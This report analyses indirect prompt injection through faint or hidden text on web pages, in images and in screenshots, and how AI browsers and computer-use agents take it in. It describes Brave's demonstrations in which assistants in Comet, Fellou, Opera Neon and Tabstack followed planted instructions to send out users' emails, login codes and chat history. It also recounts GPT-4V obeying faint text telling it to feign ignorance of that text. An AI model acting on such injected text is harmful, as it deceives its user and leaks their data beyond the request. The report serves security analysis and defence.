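# Faint text on web pages and in screenshots, and the AI agents that act on it

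## Agents that read web pages, and what makes text faint

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. A user takes a screenshot of a page and asks the assistant about it. The screenshot contains an instruction, in faint light blue letters on yellow, that the user has not noticed, and the assistant carries it out.

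Comet is an AI browser, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that reads pages and may act on them for the user. A computer-use agent operates a whole computer or phone by looking at the screen and issuing clicks, taps and keystrokes. Both usually rely on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text or actions. Such a model can sometimes read text that is too pale or too small for a person to notice, and may then treat it as an instruction. Open questions include how often agents that read such text act on it, and whether agents that work from screenshots are more exposed than those that read the page's code.

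### The agent's loop

An agent observes, decides, acts and observes again. Google sets out this cycle in its documentation for Computer Use, a tool with which its Gemini models operate browsers, phones and desktops:

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current screen.
2. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates, with a short note of its purpose.
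3. The application performs the action, after asking the user if Google's safety system calls for confirmation.
4. The application takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which proposes the next action.

The model only produces requests, and ordinary software around it moves the mouse. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes the same cycle for Claude. The loop ends when Claude replies without requesting another action or when the application reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Claude can also request several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. Because such a batch can complete a multistep action, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to approve consequential steps to ask before each action rather than once per turn.

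One of Google's sample tasks is finding a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii. An agent doing this might visit a search page, a list of fares and an airline's site, and each observation adds what the page displays to the model's input. Some of that content comes from advertisers or commenters, and the user may not be looking at any of it.

### Screenshots, page code, or both

Agents differ in what they receive at the observation step. A screenshot-based agent gets an image of the rendered screen and answers with positions on it. Other agents get page code, the structured text of a page that a program can read directly. Page code includes the HTML, the document tree that the browser builds from it (the DOM), and the accessibility tree, which lists headings, buttons and text boxes for screen readers. A hybrid agent gets both page code and screenshots.

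Google's Computer Use and Anthropic's computer use tool are both screenshot-based. So is the ComputerToolset that OpenAI offers in its guide for GPT-6-series models.

Playwright MCP connects a language model to the browser automation software Playwright and works from page code. According to Playwright, it operates on the accessibility tree, "not pixels", and needs no vision model. For a to-do list, the model receives a few lines of text. One line gives a text box, its label and a reference such as "e5", which the model uses to type into the box. OpenAI's BrowserToolset also works this way. In OpenAI's sample program, a model fills in a visitor badge form using the page's text and a list of its two controls, without any image.

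When Anthropic moved computer use out of beta in 2026, it added a tool that reads the structure of the page "alongside the screenshot", according to its *Build production agents with computer use*. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documentation recommends reading the structure first, because it often takes less processing than a screenshot and its references to page elements still work after small shifts in layout. It recommends screenshots where the structure contains little useful information, as with embedded video or interfaces drawn on a canvas, and where the visual layout matters.

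The same division holds on phones. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined five open-source Android agents in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*. Four of them work from screenshots alone, and the fifth, MobA, also uses the phone's list of interface elements.

The three categories are best read as descriptions of a set-up, and sometimes of a single step within a task, because the same product can fit more than one. Playwright MCP can take screenshots on request, a developer can have OpenAI's BrowserToolset return images, and Anthropic lets developers switch on both of its tools in one request. Anyone comparing how exposed these agents are therefore has to establish what the model received when it went wrong.

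### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in content that an AI system might read, such as a web page, an email or a product review, so that the system follows it instead of, or as well as, the user's request. The attacker never contacts the system directly, but waits for somebody's agent to read the content.

Conventional software normally keeps commands and data apart. If a blog post contains the words "delete all files", a browser only displays them. A language model has no equivalent separation. It takes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched material as one sequence and responds to the whole. Parts of that sequence are labelled, however. In Anthropic's interface, for example, a screenshot goes back to Claude in a user-role message, with a tag marking it as a tool result. The tag is evidence of where the material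 came from, but the model has to learn in training to give it weight, and may give it too little.

A single screenshot can contain the site's text, an advertisement and a stranger's comment, so a tag on the whole image cannot distinguish them.

Product design can make matters worse. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, quotes an earlier finding by Brave, the browser company where Chaikin and Sahib work, that Comet passed page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. Better labelling does not remove the underlying problem. Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, says that language models are gullible and that people need them to be, because they are useful only to the extent that they follow instructions. An agent that fills in a form has to follow the line that asks for the date as day, month and year, and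 often the line that tells visitors to press "Continue". It could not do its job if it ignored every instruction on a page, so it has to judge which ones serve the user's request.

Willison called this problem "currently intractable" in 2023. Developers have since trained their models against it, but describe the results cautiously. Anthropic reports that it has trained Claude to resist injections and has added classifiers (separate models that scan incoming pages and screenshots), but warns in the same documentation that Claude "sometimes follows instructions found in page content even when they conflict with yours". OpenAI warns more briefly in its guide, "Page content can influence the model." Training seems able to strengthen these systems' tendency to separate the user's request from page content, but not to guarantee that they will.

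The consequences depend on what the agent can access. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one site from reading the user's data on another. Chaikin and Sahib point out that this protection is irrelevant when the agent acts with the user's logins, because it can open the user's bank site or email account just as the user could.

### Faint text and what it is not

Faint text is text that the browser renders but a user is likely to miss because it is tiny or has low contrast. It is easy to check the pixels for rendered text, but whether a user will miss it is a guess, because that depends on the display, the lighting, the user's eyesight and how closely they are looking.

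Unlike faint text, hidden text is in the page's code but is not drawn by the browser, perhaps because the page's author has set the element's style to invisible. It therefore does not appear in a screenshot. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *VPI-Bench* that attacks through HTML or the DOM work on agents that parse the page's structure but not on agents that rely on rendered screenshots.

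An attacker can also use pixel noise, which consists of small changes to an image, calculated to push a model towards a chosen action without written instructions. Cao and colleagues cite WebInject, a method that adds optimised noise while the browser renders the page. Faint text needs no such calculation because, when it works, the model reads the words.

Enlarging the screenshot and turning up its contrast distinguishes faint text, noise and hidden page text. The faint text becomes legible, the noise still doesn't form words, and the hidden text doesn't appear because it was never in the image.

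A few cases fall outside this scheme. Many phones have rounded corners, but their screenshots are full rectangles. Zhang and colleagues could therefore place text in corner areas that appear in the screenshot but not on the physical display, so no user could see it however dark it was.

At the other extreme, an injection can be in plain sight. Cao and colleagues used pop-ups, chat messages and emails that they describe as typically easy for people to detect. They assumed that the user has handed over the task and is not supervising. An attacker benefits from making text faint only if somebody might look at the page, whether the user, the site's owner or a moderator. Evidence that agents obey conspicuous text shows that they are open to instructions from a page, but not whether they would also pick up text that a person would overlook.

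### Measuring faintness: opacity and contrast

Opacity measures how strongly text covers what lies behind it, from 0% (invisible) to 100% (solid). At 2% opacity, each pixel inside a letter is 2% text colour and 98% background.

The contrast ratio measures the result. It comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets standards for the web, and W3C's *Technique G18* gives the formula:

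contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one. Relative luminance is brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). To compute it, divide each of a pixel's red, green and blue values by 255 to get a number c, and convert c to ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, or to c / 12.92 if c is 0.04045 or less. Then multiply the red result by 0.2126, the green by 0.7152 and the blue by 0.0722, and add the three products. The contrast ratio runs from 1:1 for identical colours to 21:1 for black on white. The guidelines' minimum is 4.5:1 for text smaller than 18 point, or smaller than 14 point if bold.

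Take black text at 2% opacity on a white page. White has the value 255 in each channel and black has 0, so the letters come out at 0.98 × 255, which rounds to 250. Dividing by 255 gives about 0.980, and the conversion turns that into a relative luminance of about 0.956. The ratio is then (1 + 0.05) / (0.956 + 0.05), or about 1.04:1. The same arithmetic gives these values for other opacities:

| Opacity of black text on white | Pixel value (0–255) | Relative luminance | Contrast ratio |
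|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 21:1 |
| 54% | 117 | 0.178 | 4.6:1 |
| 5% | 242 | 0.888 | 1.12:1 |
| 3% | 247 | 0.930 | 1.07:1 |
| 2% | 250 | 0.956 | 1.04:1 |

Black text on white needs an opacity of about 54% to meet the W3C's accessibility minimum, a contrast ratio of 4.5:1. The W3C chose that ratio so that people can read text, and text that fails it is not necessarily faint enough to go unnoticed. A grey caption at 4:1, for example, may be tiring to read but still easy to notice. The guidelines do not set a ratio below which people stop noticing text. Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier work, put that limit at an opacity of roughly 5% under normal viewing conditions. They chose 2% to 5% for their own overlays and called this range a "theoretical stealth threshold". It is a reasonable starting point, but it does not replace asking people what they saw.

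Opacity has a hard lower limit below which text can't be seen in a screenshot, at least in ordinary images with 256 levels per channel. Black text on white at less than about 0.2% opacity rounds to 255, the same value as the background, so it doesn't appear in the screenshot and counts as hidden page text.

The contrast ratio also leaves out hue and size, which both affect whether a person notices text. The formula compares only luminance, so light blue (RGB 173, 216, 230) on pure yellow has a ratio of only about 1.4:1, although the two colours are plainly different. Solid black letters two pixels high on white have a ratio of 21:1, but most readers would take them for a line or a speck of dirt. A study that reports only opacity or only contrast therefore describes its text incompletely.

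### From GPT-4V to agents that click

Faint text was among the first things people tried on GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images. On 14 October 2023 Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, posted what looked like a blank white square. It contained instructions in off-white lettering not to describe the text, to claim ignorance, and to mention a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora. When Goodside asked what the image said, GPT-4V answered that it did not know and added that Sephora had 10% off, as Willison recorded the same day. In his post, which DailyAI reproduces, Goodside presented the picture as an unobtrusive background for a website. This was a single exchange with no count of attempts or failures, so it shows that a model could read and obey such text but not how reliably. The model only wrote a reply in this exchange, so the harm was limited to a misleading sentence.

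A year later, on 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use as a public beta, together with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that day that the model worked by viewing the screen. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude could move a cursor, click and type on a virtual keyboard when run with the right software. This meant that an instruction in off-white text could now, at least in principle, lead a model to click on something.

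## How faint text reaches a model through screenshots and through page code

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SnapGuard* that screenshots increase the threat of prompt injection, because most defences inspect text and a screenshot-based agent gives them only an image. A related argument is that an image can contain words that are not in the page's code. Both arguments are about how the systems work, and one way to check them is to trace a line of text from the page to the model.

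Suppose a seller on a shopping site adds a line to a product description telling AI agents to put an extended warranty in the basket. The font size is 8 pixels and the colour is RGB 247, 247, 247 on white. This colour is the same as black at 3% opacity and has a contrast ratio of about 1.07:1. A user then asks an agent to buy the product.

### The screenshot route

The browser positions the line and draws it. The resulting image contains no characters, only pixels slightly darker than their surroundings. Browsers smooth the edges of letters by giving edge pixels colours between those of the text and the background. In very small text, few pixels get the full text colour, so the actual contrast is often below the calculated 1.07:1.

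The agent's software then captures an image. Anthropic's computer use tool captures the whole display, while its browser use tool captures only the viewport, the part of the page currently in the window. If the line is further down the page, it isn't in the image until the agent scrolls.

The file format matters too. PNG keeps every pixel value, but JPEG saves space by discarding small differences in brightness, which are all that distinguish faint letters from their background. Anthropic's *Vision* documentation warns that heavy JPEG compression can make even ordinary text difficult to read.

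The next step is scaling. Models accept images only up to a certain size, and developers often shrink screenshots further to save money and make clicks more accurate. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends starting with 1280 × 720 pixels for the Claude 4.6 family and 1920 × 1080 for Claude Opus 4.7. Reducing a screenshot from 1920 to 1280 pixels wide shrinks everything in it to two-thirds of its original height and width, so 8-pixel text becomes about 5.3 pixels high. That font size includes the tails of letters such as "p" and "g". A lower-case "x" is roughly half as tall, so it shrinks from about 4 pixels to fewer than 3.

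The table shows the same arithmetic for the sizes in Anthropic's documentation. Claude 4.7 and later models have the higher image limit, and older models have the standard one.

| Original screenshot | Size the model receives | Height of 8-pixel text |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 1920 × 1080 (higher limit, no reduction) | 8 pixels |
| 1920 × 1080 | 1456 × 819 (standard limit) | 6.1 pixels |
| 1920 × 1080 | 1280 × 720 (recommended for Claude 4.6) | 5.3 pixels |
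| 3840 × 2160 | 2576 × 1449 (higher limit) | 5.4 pixels |
| 3840 × 2160 | 1456 × 819 (standard limit) | 3.0 pixels |

These are heights in the captured image, which can differ from the font size in the page's code. High-density displays often use two screen pixels in each direction for each pixel in the code. On such a display, the seller's line would be 16 pixels high in the screenshot and still about 5.3 pixels high after a reduction from 3840 to 1280.

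Shrinking also generally lowers the contrast of thin strokes. At this font size, a stroke may be only one pixel wide. When the screenshot shrinks from 1920 to 1280 pixels wide, each new pixel is as wide as one and a half old ones, so the stroke fills at most two-thirds of a new pixel. If the software averages the area each new pixel covers, the stroke's difference from white falls from 8 levels to about 5, giving a pixel value of 250. That is the same value as black text at 2% opacity, with a contrast ratio of 1.04:1. Where a stroke straddles two new pixels, each has a value of about 252. Other resizing methods give somewhat different values.

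Scaling can't be relied on as a protection, because developers have good reasons to avoid it. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide recommends the "original" detail setting for screenshots, which keeps the full resolution up to 10.24 million pixels and makes clicks more accurate. A 3840 × 2160 screenshot has about 8.3 million pixels, so it would not be shrunk. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends the same setting for low-contrast scans and fine text, because small details tend to degrade first when an image shrinks. The setting also preserves faint text such as the seller's line.

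Zooming can restore detail lost when a screenshot is scaled down. With Anthropic's computer use tool, Claude can request one region of the display at full resolution, and does so when a user asks about text too small to read in the overview. This option is on by default in the current version, but developers had to switch it on in the previous one. If the user asks the agent to check the small print, the agent may well see the line at its original 8 pixels.

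Next, the system divides the image into patches. Claude's are 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1280 × 720 screenshot becomes 46 × 26 = 1,196 patches. If letters are about half as wide as they are high, one patch could hold about ten characters of the seller's line after scaling, or about seven in the unscaled 1920-pixel image. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* counts 35,344 patches for a 6000 × 6000 image at "original" detail, which is over the limit, and 2,500 at "high" detail. Those numbers are 188² and 50², so the "high" setting shrinks each side to roughly 27% of its length, and 8-pixel text to about 2 pixels.

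The model converts each patch into a list of numbers and processes these together with the user's request. It does not need a separate OCR step to extract the text, because it learned in training to relate patterns in patches to words. Nothing in its input labels the line as pale or tiny. The model could infer this from the pixels, but if it recognises the words without registering their colour, the line looks like any other part of the product description.

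### The page-code route

The same line is in the page's HTML as an ordinary string of characters. Its colour and size are in the styling rules, which may be next to the text or in a separate file.

Agents rarely pass all of this to the model. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)", which takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in a snapshot of the accessibility tree. Each entry in the snapshot has a role, a label, a description and a focus state, but no colour or font size. HTML preserves more, and in the experiments in *Read More, Think More* (2026) it also included layout information from the page's styling rules. Compact formats therefore tend to leave out the evidence that a line is faint.

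The software may filter the text during or after extraction. Anthropic specifies that its read_page function should return visible elements by default, and that get_page_text should return visible text, with priority for the main article. But the developer's own software does the filtering, and Anthropic notes that its interface does not enforce these conventions. The seller's line could also count as "visible". A simple visibility check tests whether the styling rules switch an element off, and text at 3% opacity passes because the browser still draws it.

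Page code makes a stricter filter possible because a browser can report the colour and font size it applies to any element. A program can compare the text colour with the background colour to compute the contrast ratio, and flag the line at 1.07:1 before the model receives it. Background pictures and semi-transparent layers complicate the calculation, but the program can still get the text's location from the browser. In a screenshot, the program must find the letters before it can measure them, and their faintness makes that harder.

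If no filter removes the line, it enters the prompt as exact characters, with no loss from compression or scaling. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests agents on the accessibility tree partly because injected content is certain to appear there exactly as written. At 0.1% opacity, the seller's line would leave no trace in an ordinary screenshot, but an agent reading the HTML would receive it in full, just as it receives the page's main heading.

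Agents that read screenshots and agents that read page code can both receive faint text in a page's own HTML, as Cao and colleagues note of the injections in their benchmark, but page code delivers it more reliably. The argument that screenshots increase exposure therefore does not hold for this kind of text.

### What only the pixels carry

The argument works much better if the seller puts the line in the product photo. The words then exist only as pixels, and the page code contains the image file's address and perhaps a short alternative text for blind users, which the seller also writes and can keep harmless. One of the attackers Du and colleagues consider is a seller who uploads manipulated product images. Such a seller doesn't need control over the site's code, and many sites strip styling from users' text but accept their pictures.

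Like pictures, canvases appear in the page code without the words on them. A canvas is an area of a page where a script draws directly, as in many online games and design programs. According to Anthropic, the accessibility tree also often lacks a useful entry for remote-desktop windows and frames from other sites. Advertisements often sit in such frames. Claude falls back on screenshots in these cases, so even an agent that prefers page code takes in pixels from some of the places that outsiders control.

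Text can also come from another program. In one of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues built for Android, a malicious app draws a nearly transparent window over the whole screen. Touches pass through the window, so the phone behaves normally, but a screenshot includes the window's text. The attacker has to get the app installed with permission to draw over other apps, which is harder than uploading a photo. However, the attack can work even if the website the agent is visiting contains nothing malicious.

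Whether an overlay reaches the model depends on how the software takes the screenshot. A screenshot of the whole display includes windows from other programs, while one the browser takes of its own viewport normally does not. Overlays are therefore mainly a problem for computer-use agents, and less so for AI browsers that capture only their own pages.

A filter that checks page text cannot catch the instruction in the photo, because it takes characters as input and the photo's words exist only as pixels. Running OCR on the screenshot first would give the filter text to check, although Du and colleagues point out that weak contrast hinders this kind of extraction. Their objection applies to text filters but not to every defence, since some, such as Anthropic's classifiers, do examine images.

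### What only page code carries

Hidden page text doesn't appear in a screenshot but can still reach a model through the page code. It includes HTML comments, elements that the styling rules switch off, text positioned outside the visible area, and labels for screen readers. Raw HTML contains all of it. The accessibility tree normally leaves out comments and switched-off elements but keeps the labels and much of the off-screen text, because blind users need them. Developers can't simply discard everything the browser doesn't draw, since a button that shows only an icon may have its name in a screen-reader label.

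A screenshot is safer than page code for all such text because it never gives the model the words, so the protection does not depend on the model's judgement.

Attacks through page code can be very effective. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes an experiment on agents that read the accessibility tree. For each of five websites, a program searched for a string of text that would trigger the attacker's chosen action whatever the user had asked for. The program optimised each string on 25 requests, and the researchers then tested it on 200. An attack counted as successful if the agent's reply had a valid format and called the targeted function. The success rate was at least 83% on every site. This is strong evidence that page code alone is enough to hijack an agent, but the experiment did not test the same agents with screenshots.

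A hybrid agent reads both screenshots and page code, so an attacker can reach it with a photo or a hidden element, whichever is easier to place. The agent also has two records of the same page, and a mismatch between them could serve as a warning if the model or other software compares them.

### A page that reads differently in code and on screen

A page's screenshot and its code can differ even when the text is neither faint nor hidden. In December 2025 the security company LayerX tested a web page whose code contained mostly harmless fan fiction about a video game and a short stretch of apparent gibberish. According to Paz, a researcher at the company, the page used a custom font as a substitution cipher. A font file determines which shape the browser draws for each character, and this one displayed the gibberish as readable instructions that would have given an attacker remote control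 of the user's computer. The fan fiction appeared as meaningless characters, one pixel high and in the background colour.

LayerX asked eleven assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. All of them said it posed no security concern. They had read the fan fiction in the code, while a user would have seen the instructions.

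The attack LayerX tested targeted the user rather than the agent, so it was not a prompt injection like the one in Chaikin and Sahib's Comet test, but it shows that page code can differ from what is on the screen. The result is narrower than Paz's claim that a custom font can compromise "every AI system in the market", because the test covered assistants that fetch and parse HTML without rendering the page. A screenshot would have contained the instructions as the user saw them, although a model might still have failed to recognise them as dangerous.

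According to Paz, most of the companies that LayerX contacted considered the matter out of scope because it involved social engineering. Google first gave the report a high priority and later closed it. Microsoft was the only company to address the problem fully.

### Experiments that change only what the agent sees

A proper comparison would keep the model, page and task the same and change only the observation. Two studies come close.

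*RedTeamCUA* (2025) tests computer-use agents with malicious instructions in forum posts, shared documents and chat messages. One part compares agents that receive only screenshots with the same agents when they also receive the accessibility tree. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. In the table, "CUA" marks a version built specifically for computer use. Operator is OpenAI's computer-use agent, shown with and without its requests for the user's confirmation.

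| Agent | Attack success, screenshot only | Attack success, screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 33.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet CUA | 31.2% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet CUA | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Operator without checks | 30.9% | 20.7% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 8.5% |

Adding the tree lowered attack success for every agent except Operator with its checks on, whose rate was already low. *RedTeamCUA* suggests that agents recognise an injection more easily when they also receive it as text. Attack success may also have fallen because the agents completed fewer tasks. Operator's success at the user's own task fell from 76.8% to 60.6% when it received the tree, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet CUA fell from 96.2% to 84.4%. But this can't fully explain the drop, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about as many tasks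 as before, 96.3% against 96.8%, while attack success against it fell by eight points.

The result doesn't easily apply to faint text. The injections in *RedTeamCUA* were ordinary text, which the agents could already read in the screenshot. With faint text, the tree might give the agent a clear copy of an instruction it would otherwise have missed, so adding the tree could increase the exposure.

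The other comparison, in an appendix to *It's a TRAP!*, runs in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on a copy of Google Calendar that contained injected links and buttons. It clicked on them in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the accessibility tree alone, and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with a screenshot added. The difference is not statistically significant, but the samples are small enough that a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of about ten.

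Neither study compared agents given only screenshots with agents given only page code, and neither used faint text. No published experiment appears to have made that comparison with faint text. Such an experiment would also need to measure task success, because the format in which an agent receives a page also affects how competent it is. *Read More, Think More* found that when agents switched from the accessibility tree to HTML, smaller models tended to lose more performance than larger ones from the same family.

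Until then, the claim that screenshots widen the exposure rests on reasoning about how agents are designed. That reasoning supports the claim for pictures, canvases and overlays, but not for hidden page text or faint text in the HTML. The table shows what each kind of agent would receive before any defence removes suspicious content.

| Type of text | Screenshot-based agent | Agent that reads only page code | Hybrid agent |
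|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text in the page's HTML | Pixels, possibly too degraded to read | Exact characters, usually without colour or size | Both |
| Hidden page text | Nothing | Exact characters, depending on the extraction method | Exact characters, depending on the extraction method |
| Faint words in a picture | Pixels, possibly too degraded to read | Nothing, apart from any alternative text | Pixels |
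| Faint words on a canvas or in a video | Pixels, possibly too degraded to read | Usually nothing | Pixels |
| Faint text in a frame from another site | Pixels, possibly too degraded to read | Often nothing | Pixels, sometimes characters too |
| Faint overlay from another program | Pixels, if the capture covers the whole display | Nothing | Pixels, if the capture covers the whole display |
| Text that a custom font redraws | The words that the user sees | The underlying characters | Both versions, which differ |

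## Demonstrations in AI browsers

On 21 October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib published an attack on Comet that used faint words in an image. A model can read such text only from the image's pixels. Brave carried out the attack on the finished product, where the assistant had its usual access to a user's accounts.

### The screenshot attack on Comet

Chaikin, who did the research, and Sahib describe the attack in four steps:

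1. Setup: the attacker puts instructions in web content in a form that people find hard to see. Brave used faint light blue text on a yellow background in an image.
2. Trigger: the user takes a screenshot of the page.
3. Injection: text recognition extracts the words, and Comet passes them to its language model without distinguishing them from the user's question.
4. Exploit: the model follows the instructions and misuses the browser's tools.

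In the demonstration, as Willison (2025) describes it, the page displayed a picture of a yellow wall with weathered wooden shutters, and the user asked who the author was. The assistant reported reading an attached file, then followed instructions in the picture to open the user's Perplexity account page, find an email address, and visit an outside web address with the email address added to it. That visit delivers the email address to whoever runs the outside site. An email address is a minor loss, but the assistant used the user's login to get it.

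In at least one run on one version of Comet, faint text led to an action in a user's account. Brave doesn't say how many runs it tried or how many failed.

Brave's post also gives no colour values or font size, so readers can't calculate the contrast ratio. The ratio of 1.4:1 for light blue on pure yellow is only a rough guide, because Brave's background was a picture of a wall and the contrast probably varied from letter to letter. In the same post, Chaikin and Sahib call the text "hard to see", "nearly-invisible" and "imperceptible". These descriptions differ in meaning, and Brave reports no test with people that would show which is accurate.

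It is also unclear how Comet read the words. Chaikin and Sahib suspected OCR but couldn't tell, because Comet's source code isn't public. If an OCR program extracted the words first, the model received ordinary characters without their colour or size, much as it would have from page code. The demonstration would then be evidence that OCR software could read the faint text and that the model followed the instructions in it, but not that the model itself could read faint text. If the model worked directly from the pixels, the demonstration is evidence that it both read the faint text and followed the instructions.

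In Brave's demonstration, the user, not the agent's software, took the screenshot and attached it to a question. A model may trust a file from the user more, because people often attach pictures of instructions they want it to follow. That could have made Comet easier to attack than an agent that takes its own screenshots. But the attack depended on somebody taking a screenshot of the right page, whereas an automatic loop captures every page the agent visits.

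### Perplexity's response

Brave discovered the flaw and reported it to Perplexity on 1 October 2025. The next day, Brave gave notice that it would publish the details. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Perplexity made Comet free to everyone that same day, after about three months in which only subscribers to its most expensive plan and some people from a waiting list could use it. Brave published the details on 21 October.

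Brave's post mentions no reply from Perplexity, no fix and no retest. Willison wrote on the day of publication that it was unclear whether Perplexity had mitigated the flaw. A day later, PPC Land reports, Perplexity's security team published a post on prompt injection in Comet that called the problem unsolved "across the industry". PPC Land also quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed", but this referred to a different flaw, which Brave had disclosed in August. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) mentions the screenshot finding and includes OpenAI's comments on its own browser, but none from Perplexity. None of these accounts establishes whether Perplexity fixed the screenshot flaw.

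Perplexity knew about the wider weakness before it launched Comet, because it had commissioned an audit from the security company Trail of Bits. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that four prompt injection techniques could extract a user's private information from Gmail through the assistant. It attributes the vulnerabilities to a failure to treat external content as untrusted, and Chaikin and Sahib at Brave give much the same diagnosis. Perplexity paid for the audit and Brave competes with Perplexity, so a shared commercial interest is unlikely to explain the agreement.

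### Brave's attacks by other routes

Between July 2025 and May 2026, Brave also reported four attacks in which the text reached the model by other routes: an earlier attack on Comet, and attacks on the AI browser Fellou, Opera's AI browser Neon, and Tabstack, a Mozilla cloud service that AI agents use to browse the web. The table lists these and the screenshot attack by the date Brave told the vendor.

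| Product | Reported | What a user could see | How the text reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 25 July 2025 | A Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag | Page text |
| Fellou | 20 August 2025 | The full instruction | Page content; Brave doesn't specify code or screenshot |
| Comet | 1 October 2025 | Faint light blue words on yellow | The user's screenshot |
| Opera Neon | 14 October 2025 | Nothing | HTML |
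| Tabstack | 13 May 2026 | Nothing | The page's text layer |

The table shows that an attacker could reach several products without relying on a screenshot. Readers can't use it to judge which route is more dangerous, because Brave chose what to test and doesn't report unsuccessful attempts.

#### Comet and the Reddit comment

Chaikin and Sahib first attacked Comet with a Reddit comment that hid instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it but leaves the words in the page. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code from Perplexity, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted both as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. The user did nothing after asking for the summary, and the attacker only needed to be able to comment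 on Reddit.

Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix within two days. Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. On 13 August, Brave's tests suggested that a further fix had worked, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. It then found that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and reported it again. Perplexity's statement that it had fixed the flaw conflicts with these later tests. A fix that passes a retest can still fail, because an attacker can reword the instruction or put it somewhere else on the page.

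#### Fellou

Fellou's assistant followed instructions in visible text on an attacker's web page. The user only had to tell it to open the page, because Fellou sent the page's content to its model when it opened the page. The assistant then went to Gmail, read the title of a recent email, and set out to send that title to the attacker's site. Willison's copy of the text shows that the attacker wrote it for an assistant asked to summarise the page, but Fellou followed it even though the user hadn't asked for a summary.

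Chaikin and Sahib say that Fellou "demonstrated some resistance to hidden instruction attacks". They don't say what kinds of hidden text they tried, or how often Fellou resisted. The model may have recognised hidden instructions as suspicious, or it may never have received them, if Fellou discards elements that aren't rendered or works from screenshots. Brave reported the Fellou attack two months before publishing it with the Comet screenshot attack, and mentions no reply from the company.

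#### Opera Neon

In the same post, Brave said it was withholding details of a flaw in another browser at the request of the browser's maker. Chaikin and Sahib later described the flaw in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*. They placed an instruction in a page's HTML at 0% opacity. When a user asked for a summary, Neon extracted the whole HTML structure, and the assistant fetched the user's email address from their Opera account page and sent it to the attacker's server. The attack would have failed against an agent that received only screenshots, because the text was invisible on the page.

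Brave filed its report with Opera on 14 October, and Opera's bug bounty system closed it as "Not Applicable" three days later. Opera says that the system rejected the report because it lacked written steps for reproducing the attack, and that staff found it during a routine check on 20 October. They asked Brave to delay publication and deployed a fix about eleven hours after finding the report. Brave confirmed a few hours later that its attack no longer worked. Opera published its account on 23 October, and Brave published its own on 31 October.

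Opera also reported a success rate, which Brave's posts don't give. Its team could reproduce the attack in only 10% of attempts, though Opera doesn't say how many attempts it made. Opera rated the risk as low, partly because of this rate and partly because an attacker had to lure the user to a particular page and the user then had to give the right command. Opera had an interest in reporting a low figure, just as Brave had an interest in showing a successful run.

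One successful demonstration doesn't show how often an attack works. The Comet screenshot attack could have a success rate near 10%, or a much higher one. Even a 10% rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is. If ten users each ask for a summary, and each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

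#### Tabstack

Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes a later test in which Brave asked Tabstack to summarise a page containing an instruction that people couldn't see. Brave describes the instruction as white-on-white text or zero-width characters. The agent opened a form on the attacker's site, filled it in with the conversation history and submitted it, and never produced the summary.

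Neither kind of text would be visible in a screenshot. The attack on Tabstack worked because the words were in the page's text layer, so it isn't a second example of the kind of screenshot attack that Brave demonstrated on Comet.

Brave published extracts from the agent's reasoning log, which offer some evidence of how an agent goes from reading injected text to acting on it. In them, the agent describes the instruction as a direction to another page that it needs for the summary. It then records its progress with the form and never mentions a conflict with the user's request. The extracts suggest that the model read the injected text correctly but mistook it for part of the task. Such logs are limited evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that determined its actions.

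Mozilla confirmed the flaw within a day, and by 1 June 2026 it had a fix that Brave verified. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* says the company added isolation boundaries to the software that runs the agent.

#### Brave's interest in the results

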